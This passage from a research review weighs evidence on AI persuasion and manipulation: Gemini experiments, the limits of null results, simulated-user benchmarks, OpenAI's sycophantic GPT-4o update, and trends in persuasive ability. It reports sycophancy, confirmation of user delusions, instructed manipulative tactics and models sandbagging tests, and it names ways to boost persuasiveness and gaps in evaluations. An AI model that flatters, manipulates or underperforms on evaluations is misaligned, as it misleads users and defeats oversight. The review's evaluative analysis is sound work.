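| People switched sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Only the manipulative instruction beat the cards |
| People agreed to a first step (petition or adviser) | Both beat the cards | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
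| People committed money from their bonus | No reliable difference | Both beat the cards | No reliable difference |

Gemini did best in finance and worst in health. One possible reason is that the health flashcards it was compared with were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by other users. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other subjects, and the researchers suspect that its built-in safeguards on medical topics made it less engaging. If they are right, a less guarded model might do better. A developer that tested only one subject could easily misjudge its model.

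Instructing Gemini to be manipulative often made no difference to the outcome, even though it produced far more manipulative replies. It clearly worked better than the other instruction for strengthening people's preference for a fund and changing their minds about a supplement. In the policy studies, where the researchers counted the tactics, the two instructions worked about equally well, so most of Gemini's influence there seems to have come from ordinary argument.

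Some tactics may even have been counterproductive. When Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or do what it urged. When it disparaged another group or encouraged people to distrust their surroundings, they were more likely to change their beliefs. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly when a person was already resisting. To test whether the tactics caused these differences, researchers would have to randomly assign a tactic to each conversation.

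Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the two Western countries showed no significant difference. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to act and commit money, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. The researchers combined the experimental conditions for these comparisons, so the results do not show that Gemini was more manipulative or more effective in India. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign, donate or see an adviser regardless of what they had read. But the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model that looks weak in a British test will be weak everywhere.

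### Where models had no effect

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models instructed to argue for one side with models that gave information in their usual way. The instructed models clearly shifted people's views, while the ordinary answers had no reliable effect. This null result is more informative than most because the confidence interval excluded even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A slight political slant in a chatbot's ordinary answers is therefore much less of a worry than an instruction to persuade, at least over a short conversation.

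It may also be easier to lower people's confidence in their views than to raise it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers had an AI try either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that they could raise it. Akbulut and colleagues, however, found that Gemini strengthened policy beliefs. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things, since a person can move from 60 to 80 on a scale of support without feeling more certain.

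None of these experiments involved high stakes for the participants. King writes that Google DeepMind is still working out how to ethically test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and that it plans to study audio, video and models that can act on their own. Akbulut and colleagues also list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings they did not cover. A manipulator would have the most time and the most to exploit in these settings.

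### Present abilities by task

In this table, "small effect" means a shift of about two points or less, "fails" means researchers found no reliable effect or advantage, and "untested" means none of the experiments above included the task.

| Task | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shift a stranger's opinion in one text conversation | Succeeds | About 13 points, against 8.3 for elite debaters (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
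| Raise small gifts for charity | Succeeds | 21.3 pence of a £1 bonus, against 6.6 for canvassers (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
| Change a voter's preference before an election | Succeeds | 3.9 points in the US and up to 10 in Canada and Poland (Vanguard) |
| Talk people into wrong quiz answers | Succeeds | Correct answers fell from 70% to 55% (Liu and colleagues) |
| Steer experts between two defensible methods without revealing the aim | Succeeds | Experts took the agent's side 86% of the time (Anthropic) |
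| Get people to stake a small bonus on an investment | Succeeds | Both instructions beat the flashcards (Akbulut and colleagues) |
| Keep an opinion changed for five to ten months | Small effect | 1.9 points remained (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
| Shift a political view covertly during everyday use | Small effect | 1 percentage point in eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) |
| Out-argue coached debaters at human length and speed | Fails | No difference (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
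| Get people to give up money for a supplement trial | Fails | No reliable difference from flashcards (Akbulut and colleagues) |
| Make people more confident in their political views | Fails | No evidence of strengthening (*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*) |
| Talk someone out of their life savings or a vital secret | Untested | The sums at stake were a few pounds at most |
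| Manipulate one person through weeks of friendship or romance | Untested | The eight-week study concerned an economic policy |
| Manipulate people by voice or video | Untested | The conversations were in text |

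## Whether a failed test shows that the ability is absent

Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly better at changing people's minds than its predecessor and was far below the alert threshold, so it released the model without extra safeguards against manipulation. Such a result is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected a dangerous model.

### How far a null result should move a belief

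Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can manipulate people dangerously well. It runs a test that gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless models. To see what a null result would mean, imagine 1,000 such models, of which 200 have the ability and 800 do not.

| | Test that misses half of the dangerous models | Test that misses a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that raise no alarm | 100 | 20 |
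| Harmless models that raise no alarm | 760 | 760 |
| Chance that a model with a null result is dangerous | 100 ÷ 860 ≈ 12% | 20 ÷ 780 ≈ 2.6% |

The developer could announce the same null result from either test, but the weaker test should lower the developer's estimate of the chance that the model has the ability only from 20% to about 12%, while the better test should lower it to under 3%.

The starting estimate matters too. After a null result on the weaker test, someone who began by putting the chance of danger at 50% should still put it at about 34%, and someone who began at 2% should lower it to about 1%. These two people can agree on everything about the test and still disagree about whether to release the model.

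A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a result as evidence. For a null result, it is the chance of getting that result if the ability is present divided by the chance of getting it if the ability is absent. The ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53, for the weaker test and about 0.11 for the better one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this idea to tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behavior. If a method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and also against 90% of safe ones, its failure on a particular model is no evidence of whether that model is dangerous.

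Running the weaker test twice would lower the 20% estimate to about 6.5% if the errors in the two runs were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. If the first run missed the ability because the conversations were too short, the second would miss it for the same reason. A developer with money for two tests should usually run two different ones.

Nobody knows how often any existing manipulation test misses a dangerous model. Doctors can try a test on patients known to have the disease, but no model is known to have the dangerous ability, so the miss rates above are invented. A partial substitute is to put skilled humans through the same test. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments clearly separated elite debaters from ordinary online workers, which is some evidence that their method would also detect a more persuasive model. No one has run a similar comparison with convicted fraudsters.

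### What a small study can miss

A test can also miss an improvement because too few people took part. In Google DeepMind's study comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 421 people talked to a chatbot. If they were split evenly between the two models, each group had about 210.

Suppose that 30% of those who talk to the older model sign a petition. Chance alone will make the two groups differ a little, and the typical size of that random difference (its standard error) is

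√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 210) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

Researchers conventionally want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This requires a difference of about 2.8 times the standard error, which is 12 or 13 points, so the new model would have to persuade about 42% of people to sign. If it persuaded 36%, a fifth more than the old model, the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in four. Reliably detecting that 6-point improvement would take about 960 people per group, and a 3-point improvement would take about 3,800.

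Small improvements can therefore accumulate unnoticed. If each of five successive models gained 6 percentage points, the share of people who signed would double from 30% to 60%, but comparing each model only with the one before it would probably not detect any of the gains. Google DeepMind's comparison with flashcards helps reveal such gains because flashcards do not improve from year to year. Comparing every new model with the same old model would also work.

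A study of this size can still rule out a large ability. If 32% of 210 people sign, the true figure probably lies between about 26% and 38%. If the alert threshold were 60%, the study would be large enough to conclude that the model was below it. Google DeepMind's statement that its results did not come near the alert threshold could therefore be well supported, even though its comparison between models was weak. Outsiders cannot check this because the company has not published the threshold.

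### What an average can hide

Most studies report an average effect, but the worst harm may fall on very few people. If a model moved one person in 100 by 50 points on an opinion scale and had no effect on the other 99, the average shift would be half a point, which a reader would reasonably call small.

If 1,000 people talk to a chatbot and none of them comes to severe harm, the true rate of severe harm could still be 0.3%. At that rate, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 1,000 people (0.997 to the power of 1,000). Among 100 million users, 0.3% is 300,000 people. As a rule of thumb, when a study finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of participants. To lower that limit to one in a million, researchers would need three million participants and no severe cases.

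Real chatbots have problems at rates this low. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. It flagged 0.076% of them as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have had a 47% chance of containing no such case. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them.

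Most of these figures concern how a conversation could affect a user, which researchers can judge from a transcript more easily than how it did affect them. But Sharma and colleagues also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted distorted beliefs. They think this is probably an underestimate, since people who act on bad advice may never come back to tell the chatbot.

OpenAI has published similar figures for ChatGPT. In a typical week in 2025, 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, though not necessarily because of ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that this was 560,000 people. A study of 1,000 randomly chosen users would include, on average, fewer than one such person, so it could hardly measure how a manipulative model would affect them.

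Kaur shows that a clean test result can be strong evidence about common failures but almost worthless for rare ones. Her example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If there is a 20% chance that a model responds harmfully to 1% of requests and an 80% chance that it does so to 0.5%, getting through all 520 without a harmful answer lowers the chance that it has the higher rate from 20% to under 2%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that chance only to 16%. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

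### Why a test may understate the ability

Even a very large study can underestimate a model's ability if the testers did not bring out all of it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the target as the score that a motivated attacker could get from the model with comparable effort. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and the one the testers obtained.

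*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI abilities, cites the safety organisation Apollo Research's observation that models which fail a task without tools often succeed when testers give them better support. It argues that a claim about a model's ability applies only to one test setup unless it explains how testers brought the ability out. Google DeepMind instructed Gemini 3 Pro to persuade but did not report training it specifically for the task. A fraud ring could go further, for example by trying thousands of opening messages on real victims and keeping the ones that worked.

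Testers cannot fully rule out an ability, because there is always something else to try. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers a cautious rule, that testers should put in more effort than any likely attacker, but calls it probably excessive and leaves open how much effort is enough. Testers could at least publish the hours and money they spent, so that readers could compare them with what a criminal group might spend.

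Refusals can widen the gap between a model's test score and its ability. If a model declines to frighten a test participant, or becomes more guarded, as Gemini may have done in Akbulut and colleagues' health studies, the low score reflects its safeguards. To find out what an attacker could do with the model after removing those safeguards, testers need a version that does not refuse.

Most experiments also end early. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges, and many participants in such studies never talk to the model again. Some of the worst patterns that Sharma and colleagues found took much longer to develop. In one, over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or spies were persecuting them. In another, over 50 to 100 or more, it wrote people's romantic messages. The distortion usually escalated as the conversation continued.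 A ten-minute test would end before most of this could happen. OpenAI has also said that it needs to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations.

Nearly all the experiments have used text, so they cannot show what a model could do with a warm voice or a convincing face.

Ethical rules keep the stakes small and restrict how the model may behave. Akbulut and colleagues could instruct Gemini to be more aggressive with simulated users than would have been acceptable with real people. Only the experiments with real people measured whether anyone changed their mind, and in those Gemini was less aggressive.

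The volunteers are mostly paid online workers who are well enough to sign up for a study. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and these conversations were more likely to be harmful. A group of 210 volunteers might not include anyone in that state.

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, or deliberately do worse than it could.

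*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists psychological manipulation among the abilities that need testing, but because of these limits it considers current tests insufficient to rule out any given harmful ability. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a behavior researchers discovered only after the system's release.

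*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a dangerous hidden capability. A bad test is a reason to keep one's earlier opinion, not to become much more alarmed. In the Bayesian example, a test that missed every dangerous model would leave the estimate at about 21%, close to where it started.

### Why a test may overstate it

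In some ways, experiments make persuasion easier than it is in ordinary life, most obviously because participants are paid for their attention. A participant has to read the chatbot's messages and reply to several before she can finish, whereas at home she could ignore its argument, change the subject or leave the conversation.

She also hears only one side. Akbulut and colleagues' participants could not leave the browser window during the study, because a quick search would have revealed that the campaign groups were invented. This precaution also kept them from looking up the chatbot's claims or asking a friend. A real investor can search for the fund's name, and a real voter will hear from the other party. The field studies that found almost no effect from election campaigns took place under these conditions.

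Participants may also try to please the researchers. Suppose a man rates his support for a policy at 40, listens to a chatbot argue for it, and then rates it again. He may guess that the researchers expect a higher number and move to 50 out of politeness. A control group removes some of this error. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the people who read flashcards also saw one-sided arguments and gave their opinion twice, so they had a similar reason to please the researchers. But it may feel ruder to ignore a chatbot that has answered every objection than to ignore flashcards.

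Asking people to donate money is a better check, because they then have to pay to be polite. Gemini's results in the policy studies were weaker on donations than on opinions.

Finally, an opinion measured straight after a conversation may not last, as Hackenburg and colleagues' later measurements showed.

These errors apply to different dangers, so they do not simply cancel out. Paying participants for their attention and leaving out opposing voices mainly inflate estimates of what a chatbot could do to public opinion. Short conversations, small stakes and healthy volunteers mainly lead to underestimates of what it could do to one isolated person over several months. The same experiment could therefore overstate the threat to an election and understate the threat to that person's savings.

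### Tests without people

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so many developers and researchers use a second model to play the user and a third to judge its conversation with the model being tested. These tests can cover thousands of situations, including ones too cruel to try on a volunteer.

In a large recent example, *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios about matters such as consumer choices, life plans and emotional support, and ran each on 13 models, producing 13,000 four-round conversations. The model under test received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and GPT-4o played the user. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, including fabrication, flattery and emotional blackmail.

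Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They scored significantly higher than all the others and were also among the five most capable models in the comparison by a general ranking, which might suggest that manipulation grows with ability. But the fifth, GPT-5.4, scored much lower, and Yue and colleagues suggest that its training may explain the difference. If they are right, the low score reflects how GPT-5.4 tends to behave and does not show that it lacks the ability to manipulate.

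The test also measured the simulated user's resistance, which was lower when the model's manipulation score was higher (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Much of this correlation may come from the test's design rather than from the tactics working. The researchers instructed the simulated user to have a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the model targeted one of its weaknesses, but a test of efficacy needs to find out how likely a real person is to waver. The same judge also produced both scores from the same conversation, so if it rated the model as manipulative, it may have rated the user as less independent too.

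The judge's instructions probably raised the scores as well. The judge was told not to give a zero lightly and to count even one unnecessary sympathetic sentence as manipulation if the model had planned it as a tactic. To check the judge, 14 people scored 1,680 of the conversations. After the researchers adjusted for how harshly each person scored, the correlation between human and AI scores was 0.459. Yue and colleagues treat this as strong support for the judge, and it is far too high to be chance. But the AI's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores (0.459² ≈ 0.21). The humans also disagreed widely with one another.

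Akbulut and colleagues' work allows a more direct check on simulated users, because they ran similar policy conversations with both real and simulated people.

| Instruction to Gemini | Replies with a manipulative tactic, real people | Replies with a manipulative tactic, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue the goal, with no mention of such tactics | 8.8% | 22.3% |

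As with real people, Gemini used more manipulative tactics in the simulation when told to. But its rates in the simulation, both with and without that instruction, were more than double those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated users behave differently in conversation from real ones. If a developer had set its alarm threshold at 50% of replies, Gemini would have crossed it in the simulation but not with real people.

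Simulated tests are most useful for comparisons under fixed conditions, such as whether a new version flatters users more than the last one or whether a change in instructions makes a model behave better. In CogManip, telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered its score for encouraging dependence by 1.4 points out of 10 and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.0. An AI judge is accurate enough to detect changes that large, especially if people check a sample of its decisions. But measuring how many people a model would influence requires real participants, so a high score should be followed by a human study. A low score is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

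### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All the tests so far look for a model that is trying to move someone towards a chosen goal. On 24 April 2025, nine days after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o that influenced people in a different way. The new version was strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

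Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, who were not involved here.

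User approval was a particularly bad test because people tend to like being agreed with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic one were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Sharma and colleagues found that real Claude users also gave above-average approval to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values.

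OpenAI had also used such approval to train the update, by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. So the sycophancy that made the model harmful probably helped it both in training and in the trial with users.

OpenAI's old persuasion tests would have done little to detect the sycophancy in the April update. In MakeMePay, a model had to persuade a reluctant target to hand over money, and a model that gives in to everyone might have done badly. ChangeMyView measured how well a model argued against people's opinions, but the April update argued too little. A sycophantic model would have been about as likely as any other to get a reassuring score, so in Kaur's terms the likelihood ratio for this danger was close to 1, however carefully OpenAI ran the tests.

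Later tests have only partly filled the gap. Akbulut and colleagues (2026) counted eight manipulative tactics, but flattery and excessive agreement were not among them. CogManip covers both, and winning trust through flattery and excessive empathy was among the most common strategies it found. In Sharma and colleagues' data, distorted beliefs usually arose when Claude endorsed something the user already suspected, and less often from outright fabrication.

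It is debatable whether the April update was manipulative, since nobody had chosen a belief for it to promote, and it does not show that GPT-4o had a hidden ability to persuade. OpenAI's defenders can point out that the company noticed the problem within days, which supports its preference for monitoring after release. But the flattery was blatant enough for users to notice. A model that agreed with people only slightly too often might have passed the same tests and stayed in use for months.

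OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its release tests and promising to block a release over behavioral problems even when the quantitative results are good. It later added tests for emotional dependence and for conversations with people who show signs of delusion or mania, built from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to test for rare problems, because testers who look specifically for dangerous conversations do not need millions of ordinary ones. It works only for dangers that somebody has thought to include. Sycophancy could have been included, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update, but they had not yet added it to the release tests.

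## Whether growth in persuasive ability can be forecast

A test describes only the model that was tested. To set an alert threshold, a developer also has to estimate how persuasive its next model will be, because the safety buffer must be wider than the biggest improvement likely between two rounds of tests. There are three common ways to make that estimate:

- **Extend a trend.** A forecaster plots persuasiveness against the size of past models, or against their training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them), and continues the line. This assumes that whatever drove past gains will keep working at the same rate.
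- **Infer from general ability.** If persuasion improves along with reasoning and knowledge, a model's scores on general benchmarks give a rough idea of how persuasive it will be.
- **Ask forecasters.** Experts, or people with a good forecasting record, give probabilities. This assumes that they know what drives persuasion and that the question is precise enough for someone to settle later.

### Model size and single messages

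*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) provided the first detailed trend in persuasiveness by model size. In the study, 24 language models wrote 720 short messages on ten American policy issues. Then 25,982 adults read one of these messages, a human-written message or nothing, and gave their opinion. The researchers gave all the open models the same post-training so that differences between them would mostly reflect size.

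A message from a model of average size, with about 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), shifted opinions by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in size. Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion adds as much persuasiveness as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many extra parameters. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the leading models, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

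The researchers predicted an "imminent ceiling" for single messages, partly because the leading models already had perfect scores for writing messages that were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Larger models did this more reliably, and after the researchers adjusted for it, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. The leading models therefore could not become more persuasive in this way. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it cannot rule out that later models will become more persuasive in some other way.

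Persuasive ability can keep growing at a steady rate even if it follows a logarithmic trend. If developers multiply the size of their models by the same factor every year, it rises by the same number of points every year. Each point is more expensive than the last, but progress slows only when developers stop increasing their spending so quickly.

### Conversations and training compute

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, remains the most thorough study of what makes models more persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The largest model was trained with more than 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

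Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, but only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The data for these commercial models, which forecasters care about most, are therefore compatible with both no gain from compute and the full gain seen in the open models.

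### A projection that fails

Suppose that in August 2024 a forecaster wants to predict how persuasive OpenAI's models will become. The current version of GPT-4o shifts opinions by 8.6 points. The forecaster assumes that training compute will grow fourfold each year, which is about 0.6 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. The expected gain is

0.6 × 1.59 ≈ 0.96 points a year.

This gives 9.6 points in August 2025 and 10.5 in August 2026. The forecast would reach 11.8 points towards the end of 2027.

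The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 shifted opinions by 11.8 points. Researchers believe it used the same amount of pre-training compute as the earlier August version and differed only in post-training. In a direct comparison, the March version was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

The trend can also overestimate persuasiveness. Grok 3 used an estimated 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, so the trend implies it should have been about 1.7 points more persuasive. Instead, it was 2.7 points less persuasive than the March version of GPT-4o. A developer that waits for a larger model before testing persuasion again could miss most of a gain, which is a good reason to check models after each round of post-training, as Google does.

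### Training and instructing models to persuade

OpenAI presumably did not set out to make GPT-4o better at political persuasion, but the levers study also tested methods meant to improve it. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot being tested wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

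This method raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had used roughly 50 times as much compute. A simpler method, in which models learned to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, produced no reliable gain. In 2021, Beth Barnes imagined that a developer might pay for 30 million conversations to train a persuasive model. Fewer than 60,000 were enough to make a small model match a leading one, so a forecast based on the largest developers' spending is of little use for predicting what a small group could do.

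The table compares the gains. The starting level is the average shift in opinion without the change.

| Change | Starting level (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's new post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
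| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than seven alternative instructions. Two techniques that human campaigners use, framing an argument around the listener's moral values and drawing people out in a long, sympathetic conversation, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

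Personalisation did little to make models more persuasive, despite widespread fears about it. No version tested added more than one point, whether models were given each participant's opinion and reasons or trained on details such as age and party. But the models had much less information than an assistant might learn about someone over a year of private conversations, so the result is weak evidence about models with long memories.

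Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Automated fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the share was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the March version of GPT-4o than for the August version. When the March version was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

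The false claims seem to have been a by-product of saying more, not the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, with about 30% of its claims being false.

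### Counting claims

The levers study suggests that a developer could forecast a new model's persuasiveness more easily by counting its factual claims, which would take hours and require no participants. The number of claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasiveness.

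The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues allow a rough check. Their AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when limited to human speed. At 0.3 points each, the extra 25 claims should have added 7.5 points, but the difference was 4.2. The most likely explanation is that each extra claim matters less when there are already many. The slowed AI also made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so the number of claims doesn't capture something that good human persuaders do.

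The method can also fail when a new model arrives. Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same instruction to use facts and evidence. GPT-5 changed the position of about 20% of participants with a plain instruction to persuade, but only 11% with the facts instruction. The facts instruction also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, while Claude and Grok seemed to improve slightly. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 stood out for urging people to act, such as by calling their representative, and conversations with more of these appeals had larger effects. This is only a correlation, since a model may be more likely to suggest action to someone who already agrees. But a forecaster who had learned from the models of early 2025 that facts work best would have tested GPT-5 with the less persuasive instruction.

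### Inferring persuasion from general ability

Chen and colleagues conclude, mainly from a comparison with campaign advertising, that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. In their 2025 experiment on whether immigrants in the country illegally should pay the lower tuition charged to state residents, a conversation with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

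The link between general ability and persuasiveness is much weaker across individual models. Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. Yet it was the least persuasive model overall in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.4 is a similar exception, with a low manipulation score in Yue and colleagues' tests. General ability probably makes strong persuasion possible, and post-training determines how much of it a user sees.

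Comparing models by date has the same problem. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that safety scores for persuasion and manipulation gradually worsened in newer models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) added studies to its estimate year by year. Studies from 2021 and 2022 tended to find AI somewhat less persuasive than humans, but by 2025 the combined estimate showed almost no difference. The meta-analysis notes that better models may not explain this change, because the later studies more often used conversation and personalisation. Extending the trend into the future therefore partly means forecasting how researchers will design their experiments.

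### Asking forecasters

Forecasters have done fairly well on AI questions with clear numerical answers. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how prominent AI would be in public debate. The harm from manipulation depends on what a model can do and on how people respond to it, so forecasters need to be able to predict both.

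Expertise may not improve forecasts much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the answers 169 people gave in 2022 to 38 questions about risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) were about equally accurate overall.

Forecasts may also reflect a person's general outlook on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected roughly human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. If the same is true of forecasts of persuasive ability, ten forecasts from people who share that outlook contain much less information than ten independent ones.

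The hardest part of forecasting persuasive ability is writing a specific enough question. "Will AI be superhumanly persuasive by 2028?" has no clear answer unless it specifies the task, the people the AI is compared with and the time allowed. A better question would be whether a model will get more people to send £50 of their own money to a stranger than experienced fundraisers can, in a study of at least 1,000 people.

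### How dated forecasts have turned out

| Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence (Sam Altman, 2023) | AI beat elite debaters in text, but not at human speed and length | Partly right |
| Single messages are near a ceiling (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2024) | Messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 6.1 and 6.9 points in 2025 | Right so far |
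| AI could surpass elite human persuaders by supplying more information (levers study, 2025) | It did so within a year, and lost its lead when slowed down | Right |
| Gains will come more from post-training and prompting than from scale (levers study, 2025) | The best instruction for older models made two newer ones worse | Undecided |
| 15% chance of "highly competent" persuasion at least a year before long-range AI planning (Barnes, 2021) | Nobody has run the test that her definition implies | Cannot be scored |

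Altman was right that models would become more persuasive than people, at least in text. But his prediction that this would happen well before they reached superhuman general intelligence looks doubtful, since Chen and colleagues describe the models of late 2025 as increasingly superhuman at mathematics and coding too.

In 2024, researchers forecast that single AI messages could shift opinions by at most about 12 points, but warned that models trained to persuade might exceed that ceiling. By 2026, AI was shifting opinions by 13.9 points in conversation. The forecast has held up within its scope, but a policymaker who had read it as a limit on AI persuasion in general would have been wrong within two years.

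The trend in the levers study is harder to evaluate. The study put the leading models of early 2025 at 10.6 points, so reaching 13.9 through compute alone would have taken about 120 times as much compute. The companies may have improved post-training instead, or the 2026 experiments may have been easier for the AI because the debaters had chosen issues on which they expected to argue persuasively. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

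### The case for a ceiling

People have reasons for their opinions and do not give up those opinions every time they lose an argument. The levers study cites theories, including Hugo Mercier's, that there are firm psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. AI's effects fade rapidly and eight weeks of covert persuasion had a tiny impact, which are both consistent with such limits.

A persuader can also run out of good arguments, because someone who has already heard the best ones for a policy will not be very impressed by another. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

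But some of the apparent ceiling comes from the opinion scale. A person who starts at 80 out of 100 can move up by at most 20 points. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed less with its position and 3.7 among those who agreed more. If models keep improving, average scores could still level off because more participants reach the top of the scale.

Human performance is also a poor guide to the limit of persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, persuaders within the same group typically differed by less than a point, and eight hours of coaching barely helped. The AI did better than the humans by writing faster than any human can, but someone who had studied only the humans might have concluded that about 10 points was the most a short text conversation could achieve.

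### What could cause a jump

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short text conversations between strangers. A model's influence could grow suddenly if it gained a new way to reach people, even without better arguments.

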